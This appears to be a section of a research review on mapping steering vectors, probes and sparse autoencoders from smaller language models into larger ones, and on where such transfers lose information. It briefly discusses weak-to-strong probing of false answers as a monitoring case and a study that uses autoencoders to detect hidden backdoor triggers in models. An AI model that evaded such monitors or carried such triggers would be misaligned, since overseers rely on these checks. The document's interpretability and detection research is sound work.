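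Vitenko's vector, which makes a reasoning model re-check its work less often, was transferred across the largest gap in model size. On 400 mathematics questions, it shortened the output of Qwen3-1.7B, the model it came from, by 30.2%. When mapped into larger Qwen3 models, with its strength tuned for each, it shortened output by 31.9% in the 8B model, 30.2% in the 30B and 35.1% in the 235B, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in all three. Random vectors sent through the same maps made the output longer, so the maps alone did not cause the reduction. On competition problems, where re-checking matters more, the mapped vector lowered the larger models' accuracy by 3.2 to 5.6 percentage points.

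Vitenko's mapped vector even outperformed a difference of averages computed in the larger 8B model, which saved 26.7%. But the two vectors come from different methods, so it is fairer to compare differences of averages from both models. The one computed in the 1.7B model and mapped up saved 22.0% in the 8B, about four fifths as much as the 8B's own.

In these tests, both models in each pair have the concept being transferred. Gemma-2-2B can write about dogs, and Qwen3-1.7B re-checks its own work. The method nearly guarantees this, since a researcher has to label a concept in the small model, and usually checks that the vector works in that model, before transferring it. The successes show that shared concepts can transfer to a much larger model, but they don't test concepts that only the larger model has.

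### Stitched models and transferred autoencoders

Chen and colleagues also tested their maps on a harder task, replacing the whole activation. Gemma-2-2B began processing a text, a map converted its activation into Gemma-2-9B's space, and Gemma-2-9B finished the computation. They then measured the loss, which is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so lower is better. They repeated the test in the other direction, and also mapped the larger model's activation into the smaller model's space and back. The percentages compare each result with the model that finishes the computation.

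| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small | Large, down and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) | 3.29 (+4.7%) |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9.1%) | 2.81 (+1.4%) |
| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8.3%) | 2.66 (+13%) |

A round trip that starts and ends in the smaller model adds less than 1% in all three pairs.

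Chen and colleagues conclude that the smaller model limits what the stitched model can do. This fits the GPT-2 result, where the stitched model's loss of 3.08 is almost exactly that of GPT-2 small alone, as one would expect if the map carried over everything the smaller model has and nothing else. The stitched Gemma model's loss of 3.28 is much worse than that of Gemma-2-2B alone, so the map has also lost something the smaller model had, or the later layers of Gemma-2-9B cannot make good use of what they receive. Those layers learned to process activations that include the strong-only concepts, and they may work badly without them.

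The transferred SAEs also lost accuracy. On Gemma-2-2B, the original SAE left 21% of the variance in activations unexplained, and after transfer to Gemma-2-9B it left 42%. The share rose from 11% to 39% for the GPT-2 pair and from 17% to 52% for the Pythia pair. These figures compare each SAE before and after transfer, so they don't show how much variance an SAE trained from scratch on the larger model would leave unexplained. Chen and colleagues say it would certainly do better.

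The three model pairs give little support to Chen and colleagues' partial explanation for the loss, the width limit on the map. Gemma-2-2B is 64% as wide as its larger partner, compared with 67% for the Pythia pair and 75% for the GPT-2 pair, so the Gemma SAE's unexplained variance should have risen the most. It rose the least, by 21 percentage points, compared with 28 for GPT-2 and 35 for Pythia. However, the Gemma SAE is of a different type from the other two, and three pairs are too few to confirm or rule out the explanation.

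A transferred SAE is still useful as a starting point. When Chen and colleagues trained one further on Pythia-160M, it explained about 90% of the variance with 30 to 50% less computation than an SAE trained from scratch, including the computation used for the map. Its features also rotated less during training than randomly initialised ones, which suggests that many of them started close to their final directions.

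### Probes, languages and single features

Chen and colleagues transferred probes for eight classification tasks from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M. A probe that used the smaller model's full activation was about as accurate on the larger model's mapped activations as a probe trained directly on the larger model. Most probes that used only 1 to 50 SAE features also scored well above chance without retraining, but the ones for programming languages and natural languages did not. Their accuracy recovered when Chen and colleagues retrained only the classifier on the same features, which shows that the map had preserved the information but the classifier needed new weights to use it.

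The steering results vary more. For each of 20 European languages, Chen and colleagues computed a steering vector by subtracting the average activations on English text from those on text in that language. They used these vectors to steer the Gemma models on 163 English prompts and measured how often the answers were in the target language. Averaged over the languages, Gemma-2-9B's own vectors produced the target language in 32% of answers, and vectors mapped up from Gemma-2-2B did so in 22%. Steering succeeded in more than half of the answers for six languages, but in fewer than one in twenty for twelve others.

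| Language | 2B, own vector | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B | 2B, vector from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 85% | 83% | 79% |
| French | 83% | 9% | 69% | 77% |
| Swedish | 69% | 79% | 31% | 48% |
| Greek | 85% | 87% | 4% | 48% |
| Czech | 42% | 55% | 0% | 2% |
| Lithuanian | 23% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each model has a direction that makes it write Greek in more than four out of five answers, but the smaller model's vector almost never produces Greek when mapped into the larger model. Czech vectors fail to transfer either way between the models. These failures show that a vector can fail to transfer even when both models have the concept and represent it as a usable direction. Transfer worked better for languages that are common in OpenWebText, the dataset Chen and colleagues used to fit the map.

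The larger model's own vector, the usual baseline for judging a transferred one, can also be unreliable. For French, Gemma-2-9B's own vector worked in only 9% of answers, while the vector from the smaller model worked in 69%. Italian, Dutch and Portuguese show the same pattern. The larger model can clearly write French, so its own vector must have been poor, perhaps because of the steering strength or the layer.

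Chen and colleagues score each language by dividing the success rate of the vector mapped from the smaller model by that of the larger model's own vector, and limiting the result to between 0 and 1. The scores cluster near 0 (complete failure) and 1 (complete success), but the definition exaggerates this split. French counts as a complete success because its ratio of nearly 8 is cut to 1. Romanian does too, although the mapped vector produced only one Romanian answer and the larger model's own vector produced none. Lithuanian counts as a complete failure, although the larger model's own vector never worked either.

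Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well than those for languages, especially from the smaller model to the larger. Chen and colleagues suspect the map between the models is the cause, because they computed these vectors at the end of a chat prompt, next to special formatting tokens that do not occur in ordinary web text.

In their last analysis, they studied single SAE features. They took a sentence and had a language model write five others with the same grammar and punctuation but an unrelated meaning. They counted a feature as structural if it was active on all six versions, and as semantic if it was active on only some. To see whether a feature kept its role, they multiplied its strength on each token by its direct effect on the next-token prediction, and correlated these products between the original and the transferred feature. Structural features transferred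 fairly consistently. Semantic features were split, with many transferring very well and many hardly at all. A few structural features with known functions, such as two that regulate how certain the model's prediction is, kept those functions in the larger model.

Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use most of their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings, while representing grammar in much the same way as smaller models. This would fit the idea that strong-only concepts are mostly semantic. But they also offer a simpler explanation. Structural features are active more often, so they account for more of the variance, and mapping them accurately does more to reduce the squared error that the map is trained to minimise. A rare semantic feature contributes little to the total error and may transfer poorly even if both models have it. All the features in this analysis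 come from the smaller model's SAE, so the ones that failed to transfer are concepts of the smaller model. They may have no counterpart in the larger model, or the map may have missed it.

### Reading a larger model with a smaller model's tools

Vitenko also applied to larger models the tool that describes Qwen3-1.7B's activations in words and rebuilds them. One map converts the larger model's activation into a form the tool can read, and another converts the rebuilt activation back. The reconstruction is scored by the fraction of variance explained, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

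On 10,000 positions in web pages and chats, the score fell from 0.632 on the tool's own model to 0.334 on the 8B model and 0.386 on the 30B model. Leaving out steps, or starting from the smaller model's activation on the same text, shows where the loss occurs.

| Route to the larger model's activation | 8B | 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model's activation, mapped down and back up | 0.584 | 0.686 |
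| Smaller model's activation, mapped up | 0.437 | 0.500 |
| Smaller model's activation, nonlinear map | 0.465 | 0.512 |
| Larger model's activation, mapped down, described, rebuilt, mapped up | 0.334 | 0.386 |
| Smaller model's activation, described, rebuilt, mapped up | 0.318 | 0.374 |

The maps alone lose 42% of the variance for the 8B model and 31% for the 30B. Describing the activation in words and reconstructing it from the description loses another 25 to 30 percentage points. The last two rows show that the descriptions depend little on the larger model. Reconstructing the larger model's activation from a description of the smaller model's activation on the same text works almost as well as reconstructing it from a description of the larger model's own activation.

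In a second test, Vitenko checked whether the descriptions reflect differences between the models. He chose about 964 points between paragraphs of a solution, where the two models had read the same text but differed in how likely they were to start doubting it. If the descriptions did reflect such differences, the one from the larger model's activation should have shown more signs of doubt wherever that model was more likely to doubt. The rank correlation between the difference in likelihood and the difference in signs of doubt was 0.09 to 0.19 for the 8B and 0.07 to 0.12 for the 30B, depending on how the descriptions were scored. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two differences always ranked the points in the same order.

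The result was better without the text step. Vitenko mapped the larger model's activation down and measured how much further it lay along the re-checking vector than the smaller model's activation did. The correlation was 0.38 for the 8B and 0.17 for the 30B. Some information about the larger model's state had therefore passed through the map, and much of it was lost when the tool converted it to text. However, this information was about doubt, a concept both models represent.

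### Whether transfer downwards is easier

If a larger model represents everything a smaller one does and more, it should be easier to predict the smaller model's activations from the larger model's than the reverse. Chen and colleagues' stitches fit this expectation in all three pairs. However, the larger model's activations also supply more numbers to predict from, which could explain the results instead.

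Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, report a similar asymmetry for circuits, which are sets of model components sufficient to perform a task, such as subtraction. Their map uses importance scores rather than activations. It takes a score for how important each component of one model is to a task and predicts the scores for another model's components. They then keep only the highest-ranked components and measure how much of the model's performance remains, averaged over circuits of different sizes. On this measure, a random map scores 0.25.

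One paper concludes that mapping from a larger model to a smaller one is often easier than the reverse, and compares this to compression being easier than extrapolation. The evidence comes from a single pair of Llama-3 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters. When the map was trained and tested on the same task, transfer scored an average of 0.46 from the 3B model to the 1B and 0.38 in the other direction. On tasks not used to train the map, both directions averaged 0.44, and transfer to the larger model did better on four of the six tasks. The two directions also have different target models, and circuits found directly in the 3B model score higher than those found directly in the 1B.

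Shao and colleagues also find that transfer weakens as the gap in size grows. On multiple-choice questions, circuits transferred from the 1B model scored 103% as high as directly found ones in the 3B model, but only 50% as high in the 8B. The percentage fell because the directly found circuit's score rose from 0.47 in the 3B model to 1.02 in the 8B, while the transferred circuit's score rose only from 0.48 to 0.51. Circuits transferred to the 8B from the 3B model, which is closer in size, scored 45% as high as directly found ones. In the Qwen-2.5 family, transferred circuits reached 28 to 33%, not far above what a random map would give.

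A wider comparison does not show a consistent asymmetry between the two directions. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, fitted maps for all 42 ordered pairs of seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each map combines several layers of the source model and includes a small nonlinear network. They tested whether a mapped activation was closer to the target model's activation on the same prompt than to its activations on other prompts. This was true 84.7% of the time from larger to smaller models and 80.8% of the time from smaller to larger.

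Probes for false answers to trivia questions showed the opposite pattern, with higher scores when the probe came from the larger model. A larger model's probe, applied to a smaller model's mapped activations, reached an AUC of 0.693. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. A smaller model's probe, applied to a larger model's mapped activations, reached 0.658, and this is the case that matters for monitoring a strong model with a weak one. The two figures come from different probes tested on different models' answers, so the gap may have little to do with the maps.

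### Width, fit or missing concepts

A map from a smaller model can lose variance because the smaller model is narrower, because the fit is poor, or because the smaller model lacks some of the concepts. A matched-rank control would isolate the effect of width. For Gemma-2-9B, this would mean compressing the model's own activations into the 2,304 dimensions that preserve the most variance, matching the width of Gemma-2-2B, and measuring the loss. Any further loss in the transferred version would have another cause. None of these studies ran this control, but several of their results approximate it.

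Chen and colleagues' round trip maps Gemma-2-9B's activation down to 2,304 dimensions and back, which raises the loss by 13%. The upward map faces the same 2,304-dimension limit but raises the loss by 39%. A compression designed only to preserve the activation would presumably do at least as well as the round trip, so width cannot account for most of the 39%.

Bello and colleagues also fitted a map to Gemma-2-9B from the strengths of 16,384 SAE features in Gemma-2-2B. These strengths add no information to the smaller model's activation, but there are enough of them for the map to reach all 3,584 dimensions of the larger model. The error on held-out text fell only from 5.94 to 5.44. The comparison is imperfect because the SAE loses some information and is not a linear function of the activation.

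*PRISM* (2026), which transfers steering vectors between language models that call software tools, chooses the rank of the linear map between models. For three pairs of a smaller and a larger model, a map of rank 256 predicted held-out activations best. This is far below the 2,048 dimensions of even Qwen3-1.7B, so the models' width did not limit these maps. The best rank also depends on which ranks are tested and how many texts are used to fit the map, since extra dimensions don't help when there is too little data to estimate them.

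Vitenko found a loss even between models of the same width. Qwen3-30B-A3B has many more parameters than Qwen3-1.7B, but both models' activations have 2,048 entries. The map from the smaller model to the larger one still explained only half of the variance in the larger model's activations. A poor fit could be part of the reason, because Vitenko fitted the maps on at most about 70,000 positions, while Bello and colleagues used ten million tokens. A nonlinear map raised the explained variance by only about one percentage point.

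It is tempting to treat the difference between the round trip and the upward map as a measure of what the smaller model lacks, but this would be a mistake. Leave out the offsets, and let $M$ be the upward map and $N$ the downward one. The smaller model's activation is $h_W = N h_S + r$, where $r$ is the part that the larger model's activation does not predict. If both maps are least-squares fits, $r$ is uncorrelated with $h_S$, and

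$$E\,\|h_S - M h_W\|^2 = E\,\|h_S - M N h_S\|^2 + E\,\|M r\|^2 .$$

The round trip's error can therefore never exceed the upward map's. The two errors differ because of $r$, the variation in the smaller model that the larger model's activation does not predict. Concepts that the smaller model lacks add to both errors.

The difference between the upward map's score and the round trip's gives some indication of how the loss is spread. Suppose the larger model's activation has two entries with equal variance. If the smaller model predicts one of them perfectly and the other not at all, the upward map and the round trip both explain 50% of the variance. If it predicts half the variance of each, the upward map still explains 50%, but the round trip explains 75%. For the 30B model, Vitenko's figures are 50% and 69%, which is closer to the second case. For the 8B model, they are 44% and 58%, but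 the round trip would explain 68% if the loss were spread evenly. These comparisons are rough because Vitenko used ridge regression and rescaled the activations before scoring them.

The smaller model predicts most of the larger models' directions in part, so these directions do not seem to divide into one set that it predicts fully and another that it misses. This could mean that the models represent the same concepts with different accuracy. It could also mean that the smaller model lacks some concepts. A model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, and if a concept found only in the larger model overlaps with shared ones, all the directions involved would be harder to predict.

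Losses also occur when neither model is clearly the weaker one. Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment between their three models of 8, 9 and 12 billion parameters. The probes kept 81 to 91% of their performance above chance. The steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect than the probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of those 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. All three models could distinguish true answers from false ones and friendly reviews from hostile ones, so some loss can be expected even when both models have the concept.

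## Concepts that split or merge as models grow

A small model may represent a category as one feature where a larger model represents its members separately, and the reverse can also happen. Such concepts are neither shared nor strong-only. A linear map can transfer the category but lose one of its members almost completely, and the usual checks on a transfer do not detect the loss.

### Why a small model may represent only the category

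Superposition is the overlap of feature directions that lets a model represent more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in a plane, their directions 120° apart. Reading along one direction also picks up −0.5 times the value of any other active feature. When only one feature is active, a decoder that sets negative values to zero removes this interference and recovers the feature exactly. When all three are equally active, their vectors cancel, and the activation is the same as when none is active. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together.

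*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) describes this as compressing so far that some information is lost. By their measure, a network that represents five features with two neurons simulates 2.5 "virtual neurons" for each real one.

Because features interfere with each other, a network with limited width can't represent all of them. Shi and colleagues review toy networks that have to pass many features through a narrow layer. Training gives some features their own dimension, makes others share, and drops the rest, depending on how rare each feature is and how much it affects the training loss. When there are too few dimensions, the network itself can also merge features that often occur together by aligning their directions.

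The same pressures could explain coarse features in a small language model. A comma shares some properties with other punctuation marks and has others that are specific to commas. The shared properties occur more often and are probably more useful for predicting the next word, so a small model might represent only those, while a larger model has room for both. This is an extrapolation from toy networks to language models.

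### What the map does with a split

Suppose the weak model has one punctuation feature, with strength $p = 1$ on commas and question marks and $p = 0$ elsewhere. The strong model has two separate, orthogonal features, with strength $c$ for commas and $q$ for question marks. A fraction $\pi$ of the tokens in the fitting data are punctuation, and 90% of those are commas. Least squares divides the covariance of each strong feature with $p$ by the variance of $p$:

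$$M = \frac{1}{\pi(1-\pi)} \begin{pmatrix} 0.9\,\pi(1-\pi) \\ 0.1\,\pi(1-\pi) \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 \\ 0.1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The punctuation direction becomes 0.9 comma + 0.1 question mark. Its length is 0.91, so its cosine is 0.99 with the comma direction and 0.11 with the question mark direction. Steering with this vector therefore affects mostly the comma feature. When the comma feature reaches its normal strength of 1, the question mark feature rises by only 0.11.

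The mix depends only on how common each mark is among the punctuation in the fitting data. The last column of the table assumes that one token in ten is punctuation.

| Commas among punctuation | Cosine with comma | Cosine with question mark | Variance of $q$ explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 47% |
| 70% | 0.92 | 0.39 | 28% |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.11 | 9% |
| 99% | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1% |

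A researcher could easily miss this, because the transferred vector perfectly matches the strong model's own punctuation vector, which is also $(0.9, 0.1)$ when computed as a difference of averages on the same texts. In the 90% case, the map also explains 80% of the total variance of the two features, because most of that variance comes from commas. To find the problem, the researcher would have to steer with the vector and count commas and question marks separately.

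The residual always lies along the comma feature minus the question mark feature. The weak model's activation is the same for both marks, so only the strong model has a concept of this difference, even though both models share the category.

A probe transfers better than a steering vector. Transferring it uses the downward map, which predicts $p$ from $c$ and $q$. Since $p = c + q$ exactly, the transferred probe has weights $(1, 1)$ and detects both marks equally well. Noise in the strong activation lowers these weights. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each entry and one token in ten is punctuation, they fall to 0.89 for commas and 0.49 for question marks.

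The loss is also smaller if the members' directions overlap. Suppose each mark's direction in the strong model is the sum of a component shared by all punctuation marks and one specific to that mark, with all components orthogonal and equally long. The mapped vector then contains the whole shared component, and its cosine with the question mark direction rises from 0.11 to 0.58. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of such overlap. It derived directions in Pythia-160M for categories such as fruit and for their members, and added them to the model's activations. A member's direction typically raised the model's preference for the category word as much as the category's own direction did, so the members' directions probably contain much of the category's.

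### When two directions become one

Merging is the opposite case. Suppose the weak model has one direction for dogs in English text and another for dogs in French text, while the strong model has a single direction for dogs in any language. The map sends both of the weak model's directions to the same vector, so the difference between them maps to zero. After transfer, a steering vector for dogs in French text would steer the strong model toward dogs but not toward French.

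Probes also work worse here. If 90% of the dogs in the fitting data are in English text and the rest are in French, the best prediction of the English feature is 0.9 times the strong model's dog feature, and the best prediction of the French feature is 0.1 times that same dog feature. The two transferred probes differ only in scale, so neither can distinguish the languages.

The distinction between dogs in French text and dogs in English text disappears only if the strong model does not represent it anywhere in that layer. A capable model can presumably distinguish French from English, so it may store the language along a separate direction. The mapped vector for dogs in French text would then contain both the dog direction and the French one. Apparent merging may often be a reorganisation of this kind.

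Some evidence suggests that larger models share more features across languages. *LLM Forensics* (2026) uses SAEs to study hidden triggers in a 1-billion-parameter and an 8-billion-parameter model, with one trigger for French and one for German. It counts an SAE feature as shared if the feature detects both triggers well. The smaller model had no shared features in any of the 10 layers that could be compared, while the larger model had some in 13 of 27. Many of the larger model's layers still had features for only one language.

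Model size may matter less than model family. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures the share of SAE features that are active on the same problem in different languages. The share was 87–96% in a Gemma model but only 4–6% in a Llama model. In two Qwen models of different sizes, it rose with depth in nearly the same way, from 11–15% to 50–62%.

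### Splitting that comes from the dictionary

Interpretability researchers mostly use "feature splitting" to mean that several specific entries replace a general one when they train a second SAE with a larger dictionary on the same model's activations. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) uses punctuation as an example. A small dictionary may have an entry for punctuation marks, and a larger one may have entries for periods, commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general. Because the model hasn't changed, this splitting isn't evidence that a larger model would separate the marks.

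Zhang and colleagues compare costs in a way that helps explain why an SAE does this. They write each member's direction as $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is what the category's members have in common, $r_i$ is specific to one member, and $\alpha$ sets how much the members differ. All these vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal. The SAE pays for squared reconstruction error plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each active entry. When $k$ members are active at once, the costs are

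$$\text{one entry per member: } \lambda k , \qquad \text{one entry for the category: } \lambda + \alpha^2 k .$$

The single category entry gives a lower loss only if $\lambda > \alpha^2 k/(k-1)$. But a punctuation token is only one mark, so $k = 1$, and the loss is $\lambda$ with separate entries and $\lambda + \alpha^2$ with the single entry. If the dictionary has room for separate entries, they always give the lower loss, however little the marks differ. Using one entry for punctuation and another for what is specific to commas would give a loss of $2\lambda$, so training the SAE doesn't favor keeping the general entry.

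An SAE can even split data that has no finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues with data from two round clusters in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity penalties, a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 entries had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two. Continuous quantities cause a similar problem. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle. Adding entries kept reducing the loss slightly, because each one could cover a shorter arc, and the improvement stopped only after dozens of entries. In one of their simulations, a single continuous quantity used up so many entries that a dictionary of 100 million found only 3 million features. They don't know whether SAEs trained on real models behave this way. For toy shapes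 whose points also varied in distance from the centre, the improvement stopped early.

Feature absorption is a partial split. Suppose an SAE's dictionary has one entry for punctuation and one for commas, so both should be active on a comma. If the comma entry's vector also contains the punctuation direction, the punctuation entry can stay inactive there, and the SAE gets the same reconstruction with one active entry instead of two. The punctuation entry now stands for "punctuation except commas". Shi and colleagues describe a case in Gemma-2-2B where an SAE entry for words beginning with S stayed inactive on "short". A separate entry for "short" carried the information about its first letter instead. Removing the "short" entry reduced the model's preference for the correct letter by more than 6 logits, while removing any other entry changed it by less than 0.5.

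Absorption affects transferred probes and steering vectors differently. In Shi and colleagues' simple construction, the vector of the general entry still points in the right direction, but the weights that detect the concept have changed. A steering vector taken from the entry would therefore be correct before the map is applied. A probe built from the same entry would miss commas in the weak model, and the transferred probe would at best reproduce that probe, including its failure on commas.

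Narrow dictionaries have the opposite problem, known as hedging. If a dictionary has fewer entries than the model has features, the SAE can reduce its reconstruction error by merging correlated features into one entry. An SAE also mixes features when it allows too few active entries per token. According to research that Shi and colleagues cite, many commonly used SAEs allow too few.

If a small model's dictionary has only one entry for punctuation, the dictionary may have merged features that the model separates, or the model itself may have merged them. A simple test is to train a probe on the small model's activations to tell commas from question marks. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that distinction, and a linear map can transfer it even though the dictionary has no separate entries for the two marks.

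### Tests with wider dictionaries

Much of the observed splitting appears to be an effect of the dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues cite a finding by Leask and colleagues that when a dictionary doubles in size, only about a third of the entries in the larger one represent new concepts. The rest represent much the same concepts as the smaller dictionary, but more sparsely. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Leask's team took entries from a larger dictionary that were unlike any in a smaller one and added them to the smaller one, which reduced its reconstruction error by about 10%. Leask's team also trained a second SAE on the 49,152 entries of a GPT-2 dictionary. It explained 55% of their variance with only 2,304 entries, about four of them active at a time. Many entries therefore seem to be combinations of simpler parts, as "red triangle" combines "red" and "triangle".

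*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 SAEs of seven types on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. The SAEs' dictionaries had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 entries. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better, and a language model could describe their entries more accurately. But absorption worsened with size in every type, although only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Most types also did worse on a test that involves switching off a few entries to remove an unwanted concept, such as gender, from a classifier of professions.

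The absorption result is the stronger of the two. Shi and colleagues report that a 2026 audit advised against using the concept-removal test. The auditors built artificial data with known features and ran the test on a dictionary containing only correct features, with their exact strengths. The test ranked this dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. The audit did not cover the absorption measure, which is based on the narrow task of identifying a word's first letter.

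Matryoshka SAEs change the training objective. Bussmann and colleagues nest several dictionaries within one, so that the first $m_1$ entries have to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors at all these sizes:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \{m_1, m_2, \dots\}} \big\| h - \hat h_{m} \big\|^2 ,$$

where $\hat h_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ entries, and an auxiliary term is left out. An early punctuation entry cannot leave commas to a later entry, because the smallest dictionary has to reconstruct commas without it.

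On artificial data with a known hierarchy, an ordinary SAE's general entries were inactive whenever a more specific one was active, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the hierarchy. The problem also occurs in real models. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 entries had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". With 1,000 entries, the corresponding entry no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own entry. Matryoshka SAEs reduce such gaps, but their reconstruction is slightly worse. Shi and colleagues also point out that the nesting imposes a hierarchy in advance, so finding one doesn't show that the model uses it.

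Splitting may also be a temporary effect of intermediate dictionary sizes. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-entry dictionaries had a close match in every larger dictionary. This is compatible with Leask's result, because a wider dictionary can keep most of a smaller one's entries and still use many of its additional entries for variants of those it kept.

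Peng and colleagues also tracked a feature for texts beginning with the letter "a". With 512 dictionary entries, it was active on 96% of the texts beginning with "ab". With 2,048 entries, it was active on only 24%, because a new "ab" entry, whose vector contained part of the general "a" direction, was active instead. In still larger dictionaries, a general "a" feature reappeared alongside the specific ones. The temporary loss did not occur when the smaller SAEs could use as many active entries per text as the largest ones, which suggests that the sparsity limit caused the split. Embedding models don't generate text, so the result may not apply to the models in transfer experiments.

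These effects make it hard to compare a small model with a large one using their SAEs. If both dictionaries have the same number of entries and the larger model has more features, the larger model's dictionary has to merge more of them. The larger model may then seem to merge concepts that it separates, which could account for some of the shared French and German features. A wider dictionary for the larger model could instead split features that the model treats as one.

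### Which concepts appear with scale

In 2023, Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed an influential theory called the quantization model of neural scaling. In this theory, a network learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill in order of how much each one reduces the training loss, and larger networks learn more of them. This implies that the concepts only the stronger model has would mostly be ones that rarely help to predict the next token.

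Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, used this idea to interpret a comparison of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained probes that could use only a few neurons and measured how well the probes detected various features. Parts of speech and compound words looked much the same in small and large models. Factual features and some features of the context, such as the programming language, had a dedicated neuron only in models that were large enough.

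Gurnee and colleagues suggest that splitting works against this trend. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. No single neuron in the larger model would then detect capital letters well. They propose this to explain patterns in their data, but have not traced such a neuron from one model size to the next. A linear map relies on directions, and a concept can have a direction without having its own neuron. A neuron that appears only in larger models therefore does not show that smaller models lack a direction for the concept.

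Later work has applied the same idea to dictionaries. Michaud and colleagues show that if features are simply present or absent, the best SAE with $N$ entries represents the $N$ most frequent ones. If the frequency of the $i$-th feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the part of the loss that a larger dictionary can remove falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, similar to the power laws researchers observe. Peng and colleagues likewise found that common features were more likely to persist in larger dictionaries. But these results concern the order in which a larger dictionary finds features a model already has, and don't test whether larger models learn features in that order.

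Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, made a more direct comparison of all ten sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained an SAE on the 12-billion-parameter model's activations for exam questions and labelled its features by subject. They rotated the smaller models' activations into the largest model's space and counted how many of these features became active. Models with up to 160 million parameters activated fewer than 5% of them. The next model, with 410 million parameters, activated about 95%. The researchers suggest that a model needs a minimum capacity to store such concepts.

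There are reasons to doubt this. The SAE had only 512 entries and allowed one to be active per question, so the small models' low scores mean that nearly all their activations fell on the same few entries. This may be because the small models don't distinguish the subjects, or because the rotation aligned their activations poorly. Scores for most subjects also jumped almost simultaneously, which one would not expect if concepts arrive one by one in order of usefulness.

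In the same study, the researchers also applied the SAE to earlier versions of the 12-billion-parameter model. Entries for physics, law and philosophy were already active after the first training steps. The model can't have learned these subjects by then, so an active entry doesn't show that a model has the concept. The order in which concepts appeared was also inconsistent, since business concepts appeared late in training but some were active even in the smallest models.

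Other comparisons find that larger models have more features or different ones, without identifying which concepts are new. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), the number of features grew steadily across models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. But the researchers also allowed more active features per token in wider models, which may have caused some of the growth. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps the dictionary size and the number of active features fixed across ten models. Its SAEs learn how long each feature tends to stay active over a text, and the typical duration rose with model size (rank correlation 0.93). Larger models may therefore devote more features to the wider context, although the researchers have not tested this explanation. This would fit Chen and colleagues' suggestion that the extra dimensions mostly hold specific meanings.

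There is little evidence on which concepts appear with scale, and even less on splitting. None of these studies traces a coarse feature in a small model to several features in a larger one. A direct test would train probes for each member of a category, such as punctuation, in models of increasing size and record when each member becomes distinguishable from the others. Probes would avoid the need to choose a dictionary size, but they can only test distinctions that someone has already thought to label.

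## Gaps in the data used to fit the map

If a concept never varies in the data used to fit the map, the map can fail to transfer it even when both models represent it. Adding texts in which the concept varies fixes this, but it does not help when only the stronger model represents the concept. In both cases, a researcher may see that the transferred vector has no effect. A transfer can also seem to succeed when the weaker model lacks the concept, if the map is fitted on the same labelled texts that define the steering vector.

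### A concept that never varies

Suppose two models both represent how formal and how angry a text is. The weak model's activation is $(f, a)$, with formality first, and the strong model stores the same two numbers in the opposite order, as $(a, f)$. The fitting data consist of calm texts only, so $a = 0$ throughout. Every matrix of the form

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & s \\ 1 & t \end{pmatrix}$$

then turns $(f, 0)$ into $(0, f)$ and fits the data perfectly. The correct values are $s = 1$ and $t = 0$, but the data contain no information about either. The anger direction $(0, 1)$ maps to $(s, t)$, which could be anything.

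The data don't determine $s$ and $t$, so their values depend on the fitting method. The pseudo-inverse gives the minimum-norm solution, which is the matrix with the smallest entries among those that fit equally well. This sets $s = t = 0$ and maps anger to zero. Ridge regression does the same. Gradient descent from random starting values leaves $s$ and $t$ where they started, because the gradient for both is always zero, so it maps anger to a random direction.

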